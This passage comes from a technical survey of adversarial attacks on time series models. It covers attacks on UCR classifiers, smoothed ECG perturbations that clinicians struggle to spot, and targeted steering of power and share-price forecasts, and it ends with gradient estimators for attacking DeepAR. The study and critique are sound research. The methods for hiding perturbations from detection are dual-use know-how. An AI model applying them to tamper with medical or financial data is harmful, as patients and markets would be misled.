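The explanation of why image classifiers fail doesn't depend on the output being a label. Forecasters use much the same components, learn by gradient descent, and are usually trained only for accuracy on clean data. If small coordinated changes to many inputs can move a classifier's score a long way, they should be able to move a forecast too. A forecast also has no upper limit, whereas a probability can't exceed 1. Zhang and colleagues add that time series have strong dependencies over time and lack meaning that a person can read directly, which they think makes them especially susceptible to subtle manipulation. It seems to me that the lack of readable meaning makes tampering harder to notice but doesn't make the network more sensitive to it. People can see that an altered picture still shows a panda, but few could say whether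 a demand curve looks as it should.

However, many forecasters read hundreds of values instead of hundreds of thousands, which limits how much more damage an attacker can do than random noise. Forecasts also already contain errors, so a shift that is small compared with the usual error may not change anyone's decisions. Forecasters also learn from noisy series, so a model that relied on tiny differences between neighbouring readings would probably do badly in ordinary training. This kind of protection is weak for images, since training with random noise left Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier almost as vulnerable to FGSM as before. It may help more for a forecaster with a short window, because the effects of random noise and the worst-case perturbation are closer together.

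These arguments mostly concern different quantities, so both could be right. A forecast could move only modestly and still reverse a decision. Theory does not settle how trained networks weigh their inputs, or whether they behave more like the mean of the last four values or the straight line. Researchers can test this by dividing the shift in the forecast by the perturbation budget, in the same units, and comparing the result with 1, the value for "tomorrow equals today", and with the result under random noise.

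## Attacks on time series classifiers across 85 datasets

A time series classifier takes a series as input and outputs a label, such as the type of heart rhythm in an electrocardiogram. It has the same kind of input as a forecaster, but its output is either right or wrong, like an image classifier's. If attacks work about as well on time series classifiers as on image classifiers, then taking a series as input alone does little to protect a network. Any extra robustness in forecasters would have to come from something else, such as their outputs or how they are trained.

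### The experiment on 85 datasets

Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019) ran the first broad test in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*. They used the 85 datasets then in the UCR archive, a public collection from the University of California, Riverside, for comparing time series classifiers. For each dataset they trained a ResNet, a type of network borrowed from image recognition. Their version slides short filters along the series in nine successive layers, averages the results over time, and computes a label from the averages. They then altered the test series with FGSM and BIM, using an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1.

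Most series in the archive are rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, so the attacker could change each reading by up to a tenth of a standard deviation. This is similar in relative terms to the usual image budget of 8/255, which is about an eighth of the standard deviation of the pixel values in CIFAR-10.

On average, FGSM reduced accuracy by 43.2% and BIM by 56.89%. The paper doesn't specify whether these are percentage points or relative reductions, but the results for one dataset, Beef, suggest they are almost certainly percentage points. Its test set has 30 series, and the reported reductions of 56.7% and 66.7% correspond to 17 and 20 of them. A relative reduction of 56.7% would be possible only if the network had originally classified all 30 correctly, in which case the relative and percentage-point reductions would be the same.

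The attacks greatly reduce accuracy, but less than they do for undefended image classifiers, whose accuracy drops to about 0% at a similar perturbation budget. BIM reduced accuracy from 80% to 21% on Ham, a dataset for telling Spanish from French ham. On FordA, a dataset of engine noise recordings, BIM reduced accuracy by 70.2 points, and larger budgets brought it almost to zero. FGSM worked poorly at larger budgets, much as Kurakin and colleagues had found with photographs.

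Ismail Fawaz and colleagues report no random-noise baseline, but BIM and FGSM had the same limit on perturbation size, so the gap of almost 14 points between them shows that the choice of perturbation matters.

The attacks also transferred between networks. When Ismail Fawaz and colleagues gave a fully convolutional network (FCN) the series altered to fool ResNet, the FCN's accuracy fell by 38.2 points for FGSM and 42.8 points for BIM. BIM lost more of its effect in the transfer than FGSM did, probably because its extra steps fit the change more closely to ResNet. This was a fairly easy test of transfer, because the FCN learned from the same training data as ResNet and also slides filters along the series and averages over time.

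Some datasets in the archive, including Beef, Ham and Coffee, contain spectra, whose values are ordered by wavelength rather than time. The averages therefore describe one-dimensional inputs in general, and may be slightly inaccurate for the time series used in forecasting.

### Why some datasets resisted

Accuracy fell on every dataset except DiatomSizeReduction, the smallest in the archive. The network for that dataset was only 30% accurate before the attack, so it had little accuracy to lose. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues noticed that many of the other datasets that were hard to attack had short series or came from a simulation.

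ItalyPowerDemand has the shortest series in the archive, with 24 readings each, and the task is to tell winter months from summer months by electricity demand. It was the second hardest dataset for both attacks. On the example shown, they needed a budget of at least 0.3 instead of 0.1 to fool the network. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues explain that an attacker with fewer readings to alter can make less total change.

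This fits the linear account of adversarial images but fits the ResNet less well. The network averages over time before it chooses a label, so shifting a filter's output by the same amount everywhere shifts the average by that amount, whether the series has 100 readings or 1,000. Each output of the last filters depends on at most 40 neighbouring readings, so making a series longer than that doesn't increase how much an attacker can change any one output.

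Length may also matter because averaging over a longer series dilutes a short feature more, but doesn't dilute a small change made at every position. Suppose two classes differ by a short bump, and a filter responds to it with a strength of 10 at a single position. The bump adds 0.42 to the filter's average response over 24 positions, but only 0.02 over 500. An attacker who can raise the response by 0.05 at every position raises the average by 0.05 in both cases, which is about an eighth of the bump's contribution in the short series and more than twice its contribution in the long one. Resampling the same series at several lengths, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues did with images, could test either explanation.

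Simulated datasets stood out more clearly. Three of the archive's six (CBF, Two_Patterns and synthetic_control) were among the six hardest datasets to attack. A random draw of six from the 85 datasets would include three or more simulated ones only about 0.4% of the time. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence for a pattern, since Ismail Fawaz and colleagues looked for patterns after seeing the results. They suggest that these datasets were designed around shapes that people can tell apart, so changes too small for people to notice don't hide the shapes.

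That may be right, but there are at least two other possible explanations. The series are short for the archive, with 60 readings in synthetic_control and 128 in the other two datasets, so the two patterns may partly be the same one. The procedures that generate all three datasets also add random noise to every reading. A network that learns from such series has to ignore small fluctuations, which may also give it some protection against an attacker.

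### A classifier without gradients

Karim, Majumdar and Darabi (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series*, also attacked a nearest-neighbour classifier, which isn't a neural network. It stores the training series and gives each new series the label of the closest stored series. It measures closeness by dynamic time warping (DTW), which stretches two series in time to line them up before comparing them.

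Such a classifier has no gradient to follow, so Karim and colleagues trained a small neural network to imitate its answers. They then trained another network to produce altered series that fool the imitation, and checked whether these also fooled the original classifier. In their black-box attacks, the attacker saw only the target classifier's labels. Their method penalises large changes but sets no fixed limit on their size. They used it on 42 UCR datasets of sensor and medical recordings, and attacked an FCN on the same data for comparison.

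The table adds up the number of series they fooled across all 42 datasets.

| Classifier | White-box attack | Black-box attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully convolutional network | 12,550 | 4,274 |
| Nearest neighbour with DTW | 6,449 | about 6,500 |

A few large datasets dominate these totals. Wafer alone accounts for 2,805 of the 12,550. Tests that compare the attacks dataset by dataset still give the same ordering. The neural network was much the easier target when the attacker could use its gradients, but the harder one when the attacker had only labels. The difference between the two attacks on the nearest-neighbour classifier was not statistically significant.

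So the weakness isn't confined to neural networks, but the changes here were large. The white-box attack on the nearest-neighbour classifier made a mean squared change of 0.135 in the median dataset, or a typical change of 0.37 per reading. That is nearly four times the largest change that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues allowed, and it might sometimes turn a series into a reasonable example of another class. The changes were again large on ItalyPowerDemand, where the white-box attack on the FCN fooled it on 182 series with a typical change of 0.46.

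### Changes that show on a plot

FGSM moves nearly every reading up or down by the full $\varepsilon$, so the added change looks like a square wave. People hardly notice small differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels, but a line plot shows each value as a height. If a plot 10 cm high covers 5 standard deviations, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 standard deviations moves the line by 2 mm, and a switch from up to down makes a 4 mm step. These steps make a smooth curve look jagged.

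*SWAP* (2023) compares FGSM on images and time series and reports that the changes are generally easier to notice in time series. By contrast, *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) shows plots in which the original series and the versions altered by FGSM and PGD overlap almost completely. Both may be right, because the visibility of a change depends on the scale of the plot, and changes are harder to see in a noisy series than in a smooth one.

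Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Time series adversarial attacks*, tried to remove the sawtooth. Their attack looks for a change $r$ to the series $x$ that minimises

$$-\mu\,D_{KL}\big(f(x),f(x+r)\big)+\alpha\|r\|_2+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}|r_i-r_{i+1}|$$

The first term rewards a large difference between the class probabilities the network $f$ gives before and after the change, and the second keeps the change small. The last term penalises differences between neighbouring values of $r$, which favours gradual changes over jagged ones.

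The tests used InceptionTime, a leading time series classifier, and the 128 datasets of the enlarged UCR archive. The smooth attack succeeded about as often as BIM and usually needed a smaller change, measured by Euclidean length. Setting $\lambda$ to zero made the attack more successful on almost every dataset but brought back the sawtooth pattern, so an attacker has to give up some success to keep the attack hidden.

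In one example from the Beef dataset, the smooth change had the largest Euclidean norm of all the attacks Pialla and colleagues compared, yet it was the only one they judged invisible. A small norm is therefore a poor guarantee that a change to a series will go unnoticed. They judged visibility by looking at plots themselves and didn't test this with other people.

A small neural network trained to tell altered series from originals was right 62.0% of the time for BIM and 54.5% for the smooth attack, compared with 50% for guessing. It did badly on both attacks, but the smooth changes were harder to detect.

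Adversarial training did better. Pialla and colleagues added a smoothly altered copy of every training series and trained the network again. The smooth attack then succeeded less often on 122 of the 128 datasets, and never on 72 of them. But they report this only for the attack used in training. Mądry and colleagues found that image networks trained to resist FGSM were still vulnerable to PGD.

*Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations* (2025) describes an attack that leaves most of the series almost untouched. It adds rapid oscillations, instead of smooth changes, mainly to shapelets, the short stretches that best distinguish one class from another. The paper also calls the result hard to perceive, based on example plots. The oscillations may well go unnoticed in a noisy recording, but they would probably be easy to see on a smooth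 curve.

### What clinicians saw in electrocardiograms

The best evidence about what people can see comes from medicine. In *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019), which *Nature Medicine* published as *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020), Han, Hu and colleagues attacked a network that sorts heart recordings into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, other rhythms and noise. They used 8,528 single-lead recordings, each lasting between 9 seconds and about a minute. The 13-layer network trained on 90% of them and classified 88% of the rest correctly.

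Ordinary PGD added square waves that no heart could produce. Han and colleagues therefore replaced each value of the change with a weighted average of its neighbours. Smoothing a finished attack could undo its effect, so they built the smoothing into the search:

1. Run PGD for 20 steps to get a starting change.
2. Smooth the change with five bell-shaped averaging windows, from 5 to 19 readings wide, and add the mean of the five results to the recording.
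3. Compute how the network's loss would respond to each value of the unsmoothed change, and adjust those values to raise it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 40 rounds.

The attack changed the diagnosis for 74% of the test recordings that the network had classified correctly. For recordings of atrial fibrillation, the attackers tried to make the network classify the rhythm as normal, because missing the condition can lead to a stroke.

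Two clinicians, one a specialist in the heart's electrical activity, then looked at 250 pairs of original and altered recordings. On average, they put both recordings in the same class for 246.5 pairs, so the attack changed their diagnosis in 1.4% of cases.

Han and colleagues also asked the clinicians to pick out the altered recording in each of 100 pairs. The clinicians were right 95% of the time for ordinary PGD and 62% for the smooth attack. Han and colleagues call the smoothly altered recordings indistinguishable from the originals, which is slightly too strong. The heart specialist picked correctly in 65% of pairs, and someone guessing would do that well only about 0.2% of the time. The other clinician's 59% is closer to chance. Both clinicians knew that one recording in each pair was altered, whereas a doctor in a clinic would have no original to compare and no reason to suspect tampering.

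*ECGadv* (2019) reports a similar test in which three cardiologists classified 48 original and altered recordings in random order. They gave every altered recording the same class as its original. They attributed the small disturbances to the instrument, so a visible change doesn't necessarily make people suspicious. They based their diagnoses on the intervals between peaks, which the attack had changed little.

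Han and colleagues added random noise to one altered recording, smoothed the result, and repeated this 1,000 times. The network misclassified all 1,000 versions, so the harmful inputs in their study were not rare. But according to Medical Xpress's *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020), the researchers acknowledged that an attacker would find it difficult to alter data from a real device, such as a smartphone, in this way.

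### When a small change is the wrong kind of change

Clinicians can check whether an altered heart recording still shows the same rhythm, but few people could do the same for engine noise or the spectrum of a coffee bean. Pialla and colleagues instead used a nearest-neighbour classifier with DTW to check whether the smooth attack had changed a series' true class. For 18 datasets, the classifier mostly assigned the same class before and after the attack. For three others, it put every altered series in a single class, and Pialla and colleagues concluded that the true class had changed. That conclusion is doubtful because Karim and colleagues had shown that attacks can fool this kind of classifier too.

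Some researchers think the underlying problem is the norm. *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain* (Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa, 2022) objects that Euclidean distance compares readings only at the same moment. In the series 0, 0, 5, 0, 0, moving the spike one step later gives 0, 0, 0, 5, 0, which is at a Euclidean distance of 7.1 from the original. Deleting the spike gives a distance of only 5. If the spike is a heartbeat, a missing beat therefore counts as a smaller change than a slightly late one.

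DTW lets a reading in one series match an earlier or later reading in the other, as long as the matches stay in order. It looks for the matching with the lowest total cost. If $c(i,j)$ is the cost of matching reading $i$ of one series with reading $j$ of the other, the lowest total cost up to that point, $M(i,j)$, is

$$M(i,j)=c(i,j)+\min\big(M(i-1,j-1),\;M(i-1,j),\;M(i,j-1)\big)$$

and the DTW distance is the value of $M$ at the end of both series. For the late spike it is 0, because the spikes match each other and all the zeros match zeros. For the missing spike it is still 5 if $c$ is the absolute difference.

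Belkhouja and colleagues prove that a DTW budget permits every change that a squared Euclidean budget of the same size permits, and others besides. The DTW distance can't exceed the squared Euclidean distance because it comes from the best of many possible matchings, one of which pairs each reading with the one at the same moment. They present the wider range of changes as an advantage, because the attack can find weaknesses that earlier attacks miss. But it also gives the attacker more freedom for the same nominal budget, so a higher success rate under DTW would not by itself show that DTW is the better measure.

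Belkhouja and Doppa (2022), in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, instead limit how far an attack may change statistical features of the series. They report that attacks limited by a norm can move a series further than the distance between two series from different classes. If such a change alters the true class, adversarial training would teach the network a wrong label, and they found that such training can lower accuracy on real data. However, the mean and standard deviation are not enough on their own, because reversing a series leaves both unchanged but turns a rise into a fall. The features would also have to capture the order of the readings.

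The right distance measure depends on which changes in the input should not affect the output. A late heartbeat may not change the diagnosis, which is a reason to use DTW, which ignores small shifts in time. But a forecaster of electricity demand usually has to predict when the peak will come, so a measure that ignores timing could hide a serious change.

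## Image attacks applied to forecasts of household power and a share price

In *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning for Multivariate Time Series Regression*, Mode and Hoque (2020) attacked networks that forecast a household's electricity use and Google's share price. They used FGSM and BIM, the two attacks that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues had used on time series classifiers. Mode and Hoque knew of no earlier attacks on deep forecasters that take several series as input, although Dang-Nhu and colleagues had attacked probabilistic forecasters about six months before.

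The household data are one-minute readings from a single home between December 2006 and November 2010, which Mode and Hoque converted to hourly values. They trained the networks on the first three years and tested them on the last. Each network takes as input 14 hours of seven series (active power, reactive power, voltage, current and three sub-meters), or 98 values, and predicts the next hour's active power. For the share price, each network takes 60 days of average prices and trading volumes and predicts the next day's opening price.

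They trained three kinds of network on each dataset. A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides short filters along the window. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads the window one step at a time and carries a memory forward. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a simpler network of the same type. The budget was 0.2 on normalised data, and BIM took 200 steps of 0.001. The table shows how much each attack raised the RMSE.

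| Data | Attack | CNN | LSTM | GRU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Household power | FGSM | 19.9% | 12.3% | 11% |
| Household power | BIM | 25.9% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Google share price | FGSM | 16% | 12.9% | 13.1% |
| Google share price | BIM | 35.2% | 27.2% | 28.9% |

BIM damaged the forecasts more than FGSM in every case, and the CNN was the most affected. Since BIM's 200 steps of 0.001 add up to FGSM's single step of 0.2, the difference in damage comes from the networks' curvature. Larger budgets made BIM more harmful but barely increased the damage from FGSM, as with classifiers of photographs and time series.

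### How large is a change of 0.2?

Mode and Hoque don't specify how they normalised the data, but their share price forecasts, such as 0.781 and 0.662, suggest that they scaled the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1. If so, the attacker can change every reading by up to a fifth of its full range. The usual image budget of 8/255 is about 3% of the range. Even 32/255, the level above which FGSM mostly ruined photographs for human viewers, is 13%. If the share price ranged from 500 to 1,500 dollars, the attacker could report a price 200 dollars too high, and anyone could detect the error by checking the price in a newspaper.

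For the household, suppose that hourly power ranges from 0 to 7 kW, so that the budget is 1.4 kW. Govindarajulu, Amballa and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Attacks on Timeseries Forecasting*, trained an LSTM on the same household's data and measured a clean RMSE of 0.085 on a normalised scale, which would be about 0.6 kW. Now take a forecaster with the same clean error that simply repeats the last reading. An attacker who always pushes it away from the truth adds 1.4 kW to every error and raises the RMSE to at least

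$$\sqrt{0.6^2+1.4^2}\approx 1.5\text{ kW}$$

That is an increase of more than 150%, compared with 26% for the worst-affected network in Mode and Hoque's test. On these assumptions, their networks were much less sensitive than the simplest forecaster.

One possible reason is that the networks relied on many readings rather than a few. Another is that the attack did not alter the most important series, the past values of active power. Mode and Hoque list seven input series but describe attacking only six. The assumed scale of 0 to 1 may also be wrong. If they measured the budget in standard deviations, and the standard deviation was 0.9 kW, a budget of 0.2 would be only 0.18 kW, and the same results would suggest that the networks were much less robust.

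Mode and Hoque also report no random-noise baseline, so nobody can tell how much of the 26% comes from the attacker's choices. If the forecast were a weighted sum of the 98 inputs, the worst-case change could shift it between 1 and about 10 times as far as random changes of the same size.

The attacker in this experiment also has an unrealistic advantage, because the attack measures the loss against the correct future value. A simple check could reveal the tampering in the household data, because the series are physically linked. Active power cannot exceed voltage times current, and reactive power accounts for most of the difference. An attack that changes each series separately will usually break this relationship. Mode and Hoque judge BIM's changes to be close to the original series and hard to detect, which may be true of a plot of one series.

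Mode and Hoque conclude that all their forecasters are vulnerable and warn of catastrophic consequences in energy and finance. It is fair to call the forecasters vulnerable, but the results don't show that they are as vulnerable as image classifiers. A change of 3% of the input range makes an undefended image classifier get almost every answer wrong. In Mode and Hoque's tests, a change that was probably several times larger raised the average error by about a quarter to a third.

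### Large shifts in single forecasts

The examples Mode and Hoque pick out look far more serious than the averages. In the 161st hour of the test, the CNN's forecast fell from 2.10 kW to 1.36 kW under FGSM and to 0.37 kW under BIM. In the 219th hour, it rose from 4.51 kW to 5.24 kW under FGSM and to 6.94 kW under BIM. They point out that forecasting too little could leave a supplier without enough power, and forecasting too much wastes money.

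Such large shifts must be rare for these examples to be consistent with the averages. If the CNN's clean RMSE was also 0.6 kW, a 25.9% increase raises it to about 0.76 kW and the mean squared error by 0.21 kW². The forecast for the 161st hour dropped by 1.73 kW. An attack that pushes a forecast that much further from the truth adds at least 1.73² ≈ 3.0 kW² to that hour's squared error. So this could have happened in no more than about 7% of hours, unless the attack improved other forecasts. A supplier might still care more about those hours than about the average.

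The share price examples are less dramatic. BIM moved the CNN's forecast for day 11 from 0.781 to 0.975 and its forecast for day 297 from 0.662 to 0.556. Both shifts are smaller than the budget of 0.2, which is how far the attack would have moved a forecast that repeats the last price.

Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026), in *INTARG*, attacked a CNN that forecasts the same household's power from minute-level data. They altered fewer than 10% of time steps and calculated the RMSE over those steps only, to avoid diluting the damage in an average. This RMSE was up to 2.17 times that of their baseline, an attack on every step.

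Part of that increase may come from which steps they chose to attack. They say they attack when the network is most confident, but their rule selects steps with unusually wide prediction intervals. A prediction interval is the range that should contain the true value with a given probability, so a wide one normally means low confidence. Forecasts at those steps are probably worse even without an attack. A fair test would compare the errors at those same steps with and without the attack.

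### Does the attack restart at every step?

Each step of BIM should start from the result of the last, as it does in the iterative attack in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*. In the algorithm that Mode and Hoque print, each step instead starts again from the original series $X$:

$$X' = X + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(X',\hat F)\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size of 0.001, $J$ is the loss and $\hat F$ is the value the forecast is compared with. No reading ends up more than 0.001 from its original value, however many times this step runs, so the budget of 0.2 has no effect.

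This is probably a misprint. Mode and Hoque report that BIM did more damage as the budget grew, which couldn't happen if the change never exceeded 0.001. It would also be strange for such a small change to do more harm than FGSM's change of 0.2. On a range of 7 kW, a change of 0.001 is only 7 watts, yet the forecast for the 161st hour fell by 1,730 watts.

The published code offers some support. kandi's *adversarial-MTSR*, an entry in a directory of software libraries, lists an implementation of PGD and functions that refer to CleverHans, a standard collection of image attacks. Standard implementations accumulate their steps. But the entry only names the functions, not which of them produced the results, so this evidence is inconclusive.

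### Transfer between forecasters

Mode and Hoque also gave each network the series they had altered to fool the other two. The RMSE rose in every case, by 6.6% (FGSM, from the GRU to the LSTM, on household power) to 24.1% (BIM, from the CNN to the LSTM, on the share price). Inputs built for the CNN transferred best. Transferred BIM inputs raised the RMSE by about half to nine-tenths as much as a direct attack on the same network.

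The FGSM results for the share price are odd. The table includes the direct attacks, in which the same network was both source and target.

| Network tested | Input built for CNN | Input built for LSTM | Input built for GRU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNN | 16% | 13.1% | 13.8% |
| LSTM | 16.9% | 12.9% | 11.6% |
| GRU | 16.2% | 11.1% | 13.1% |

The LSTM and the GRU both did worse on inputs built to attack the CNN than on inputs built to attack them directly. A black-box attack that beats a white-box one is a symptom of gradient masking. Here the cause is probably just that FGSM's single large step works poorly on the recurrent networks, since a direct BIM attack did more damage to both than any transferred input. Still, the FGSM figures clearly understate both networks' vulnerability.

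The attacks may also transfer well because any sensible forecaster predicts a higher price when recent prices are higher, so raising all of them would probably mislead all three networks. Researchers could estimate how much of the transfer this explains by moving every recent price up or down by the same amount and comparing the resulting errors with those the attacks cause.

### More networks and more datasets

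*On the Susceptibility and Robustness of Time Series Models* (Galib and Bashyal, 2023) repeated the experiment with seven networks and five forecasting datasets: temperature, humidity, wind speed, hurricane intensity and regional power consumption. Each network reads 23 past values and predicts the next one. The damage looks much greater than in Mode and Hoque's test. FGSM raised the GRU's RMSE on power consumption from 0.02 to 0.28, about 14 times the clean error.

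Most of that ratio comes from the very small clean error. On hurricane intensity, the GRU's RMSE only about doubled, from 0.19 to 0.39, but the absolute increase of 0.20 is not far below the 0.26 on power consumption. Galib and Bashyal used budgets between 0.1 and 0.3 depending on the attack and the network, but don't list which budget went with which result. If the GRU's budget on power consumption was 0.3, its error under attack was slightly smaller than the shift that budget would cause in a forecaster that repeats the last value. If the budget was 0.1, the error was nearly three times the corresponding shift.

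They conclude that FGSM is a stronger attack than BIM or PGD, the opposite of what Mode and Hoque found. On power consumption, the RMSE was 0.22 to 0.28 under FGSM, 0.14 to 0.25 under PGD and 0.08 to 0.10 under BIM. They suggest that BIM is weak because it starts from the original input, but FGSM starts there too. The settings are a likelier cause, because the iterative attacks used steps of 0.1 to 0.2, about as large as the budget itself, and the budgets may have differed between attacks. A well-tuned iterative attack with the same budget should do at least as well as FGSM, because it can take FGSM's step first and keep that result if it finds nothing better.

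Some of the figures may also contain a copying mistake. For four of the seven networks, all the forecast errors before any defence are the same for wind speed as for temperature, 16 matching numbers in total. Rounding to two decimals makes matches more likely, but this many would be surprising for two such different series.

Galib and Bashyal also attacked classifiers built from the same seven kinds of network, which judged from a brain recording whether someone's eyes were open. FGSM reduced their accuracy from 75–82% to 54–66%. The plain recurrent network lost only 10 percentage points, the least of the seven, yet its error in forecasting power consumption rose from 0.02 to 0.27, one of the largest increases. So a network design that resists an attack fairly well as a classifier may not do so as a forecaster, although the data and perhaps the budgets also differed between the two tests.

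They then added altered series to the training data and retrained each network. The GRU's error on power consumption fell from 0.28 to 0.06 for FGSM inputs and from 0.25 to 0.09 for PGD inputs. However, they tested the retrained networks on series altered to fool the original networks, which measures resistance to transferred inputs. A new attack on the retrained networks would probably cause larger errors.

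*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2024), a study of connected infrastructure, also uses FGSM and BIM to attack an LSTM that predicts power consumption, and then adds defences. It describes the attacks as making the LSTM learn the wrong distribution. That description fits tampering with the training data better than altering the input to a trained forecaster. Tampering is a different threat because the attacker needs access before training ends, so comparisons between these results and Mode and Hoque's need care.

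### Steering the forecast

Unlike an attacker who only wants a large error, someone who wants the forecast to be higher, perhaps to profit from it, doesn't need to know the future. Govindarajulu and colleagues designed three targeted attacks of this kind and tested them on household power and Google's share price, using LSTMs with a window of only five steps:

- A directional attack moves the forecast up or down. For a positive forecast, the upward target is twice its value and the downward target is zero.
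- An amplitude attack keeps the forecast below a chosen ceiling, which could hide a coming peak in demand.
- A temporal attack does either of these, but only during a chosen stretch of time.

With a budget of 0.1, the directional attacks moved the whole share price forecast up, and FGSM did about as well as PGD. FGSM failed at the amplitude attack, where it pushed the forecast down instead of holding it at the ceiling. FGSM moves every reading by the full budget even when the target is close, whereas PGD can make a smaller change.

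Govindarajulu and colleagues argue that targeted attacks are harder to detect than untargeted ones. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to compare the forecasts' errors with and without an attack. The statistic is 0 if two sets of numbers have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap at all. For household power, it was 1.0 for the untargeted attack, 0.704 for the upward PGD attack and 0.12 for the PGD amplitude attack. When the amplitude attack was limited to a stretch of time, the statistic fell to 0.036.

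A low statistic here partly means the attack did little damage. If an attack changes only a fifth of the forecasts, the statistic can't exceed 0.2, however wrong those forecasts are. A defender also can't calculate these errors until the true values are known. The altered inputs may be easier to catch, since Govindarajulu and colleagues found that the changes contain rapid oscillations that a simple frequency check could detect.

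The value of 1.0 for the untargeted attack is hard to reconcile with Mode and Hoque's results. It means the errors with and without the attack didn't overlap, even though the nominal budget was half of theirs. A forecaster that reads five hours instead of 14 may depend more on each reading, and the two groups may have normalised the data or chosen the attacked series differently.

*Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* includes the comparison with random noise that Mode and Hoque's experiment lacks. It rates the robustness of two networks on a scale from 0 (very vulnerable) to 1 (very robust). An LSTM that predicts the output of single wind farms scored above 0.78 against every attack tested. A CNN that predicts wind power for the whole of Germany scored below 0.10 with ordinary training and above 0.46 with adversarial training.

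Mode and Hoque also found the CNN more vulnerable than the LSTM, but by a much smaller margin, and they gave both networks the same data. In the wind power study, the LSTM's input is time series of wind speeds, while the CNN's is weather maps of wind speeds, which are much more like images. This difference in input may explain more of the gap in vulnerability than the type of network does.

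## Attacks on probabilistic forecasts of share prices and electricity demand

The forecasters that Mode and Hoque attacked output a single number. A shop manager deciding how much stock to order also needs the probability of selling out, which a single best guess doesn't provide. Probabilistic forecasters therefore output a probability distribution for each future step. In 2020, Dang-Nhu and colleagues attacked two of them, one for share prices and one for electricity demand.

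### How DeepAR makes a forecast

Both forecasters follow a design from Amazon. Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus (2017), in *DeepAR*, trained one recurrent network on a large number of related series and reported accuracy about 15% better than that of the leading methods of the time. In the version that Dang-Nhu and colleagues attacked, a forecast works as follows:

1. An LSTM reads the input window one value at a time and updates its internal state.
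2. From that state it computes a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which define a normal distribution for the next value.
3. It draws a random value from the distribution and reads it in as if someone had observed it.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the end of the forecast horizon, which gives one possible future.
5. It generates many such futures, and the user averages over them.

The user can forecast any quantity $\chi$ that depends on the future values $y$, such as the return on a share over ten days or the value of an option to buy it. The forecast is the expected value $\mathbb{E}[\chi(y)]$. This generally cannot be calculated exactly, because each random draw affects the distribution for the next one, so the forecaster estimates it by averaging $\chi$ over $L$ sampled futures. The electricity forecaster used 200 samples. The share price forecaster needed about 10,000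 for its best performance, probably because so little about share prices is predictable.

### The gradient of an average over random futures

FGSM and PGD follow a gradient, which takes one backward pass to compute in an ordinary network. A probabilistic forecaster's output is an average over random draws, and changing the input changes the distribution that the draws come from. A drawn value, such as 93, has no derivative until someone specifies how it would have differed with a different input.

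Dang-Nhu and colleagues tried two ways round this. The first is the score-function estimator. Let $q(y)$ be the probability density of a future $y$, given the input with the attacker's change $\delta$ added. Then

$$\nabla_\delta\,\mathbb{E}[\chi(y)]=\int\chi(y)\,\nabla_\delta q(y)\,dy=\int\chi(y)\,q(y)\,\nabla_\delta\log q(y)\,dy=\mathbb{E}\big[\chi(y)\,\nabla_\delta\log q(y)\big]$$

The first step moves the gradient inside the integral, and the second uses $\nabla q=q\,\nabla\log q$. The result is an average over futures, so the attacker can estimate it by sampling. For each sampled future, the attacker computes which change to the input would make that future more probable and multiplies it by $\chi$. The attacker then averages the results over all the samples.

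The second method, the reparametrization estimator, separates the randomness from the input. Instead of drawing $y_i$ directly, the attacker draws a number $\eta_i$ from a standard normal distribution and sets

$$y_i=\mu(h_i)+\eta_i\,\sigma(h_i)$$

where $h_i$ is the network's internal state at step $i$. This gives $y_i$ the same distribution as before, but $\eta_i$ doesn't depend on the input. With the $\eta$ values held fixed, the whole future is an ordinary differentiable function of the input, including the steps where the network reads its own samples. The attacker runs a backward pass through each sampled future and averages the gradients.

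A small example shows why the second method works better. Suppose a forecaster draws the next value from a normal distribution whose mean is 0.9 times the last reading and whose standard deviation is 5. If the last reading is 100, the average forecast is 90, and its gradient with respect to the reading is 0.9. With reparametrization, a sample is $90+5\eta$. Adding 1 to the reading adds 0.9 to the sample whatever $\eta$ is, so a single sample gives the exact gradient. The score-function estimate from a single sample is $16.2\,\eta+0.9\,\eta^2$. Its average is also 0.9, but its standard deviation is about 16. Averaging 50 samples, the number used in the attacks, reduces the standard deviation to 2.3, but the estimate still has the wrong sign about a third of the time.

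Subtracting 90 from $\chi$ cuts the noise from 2.3 to about 0.2 without changing the expected gradient. The formula that Dang-Nhu and colleagues give doesn't include this correction, so a better score-function attack may be possible, especially on electricity demand. The correction would help less with shares, because they attacked returns, which are already close to zero on average.

The advantage of reparametrization extends beyond forecasting. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) describes it as less general than the score-function estimator but lower in variance. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) adds that the score-function estimator's variance often grows in proportion to the number of random variables, and a forecaster has more of these at longer horizons. The same paper also notes that reparametrization becomes noisy when small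 changes grow rapidly from step to step, as happens in many time series problems.

Reparametrization works for distributions that can be shifted and stretched, such as the normal, but not for the negative binomial distribution that DeepAR uses for counts, because counts can't change smoothly. It would also fail for a yes-or-no quantity, such as whether a share will reach a given price within ten days. A tiny change to a sampled price path almost never changes the answer, so the gradient is zero. The score-function estimator works in both cases.

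### Results for shares and electricity

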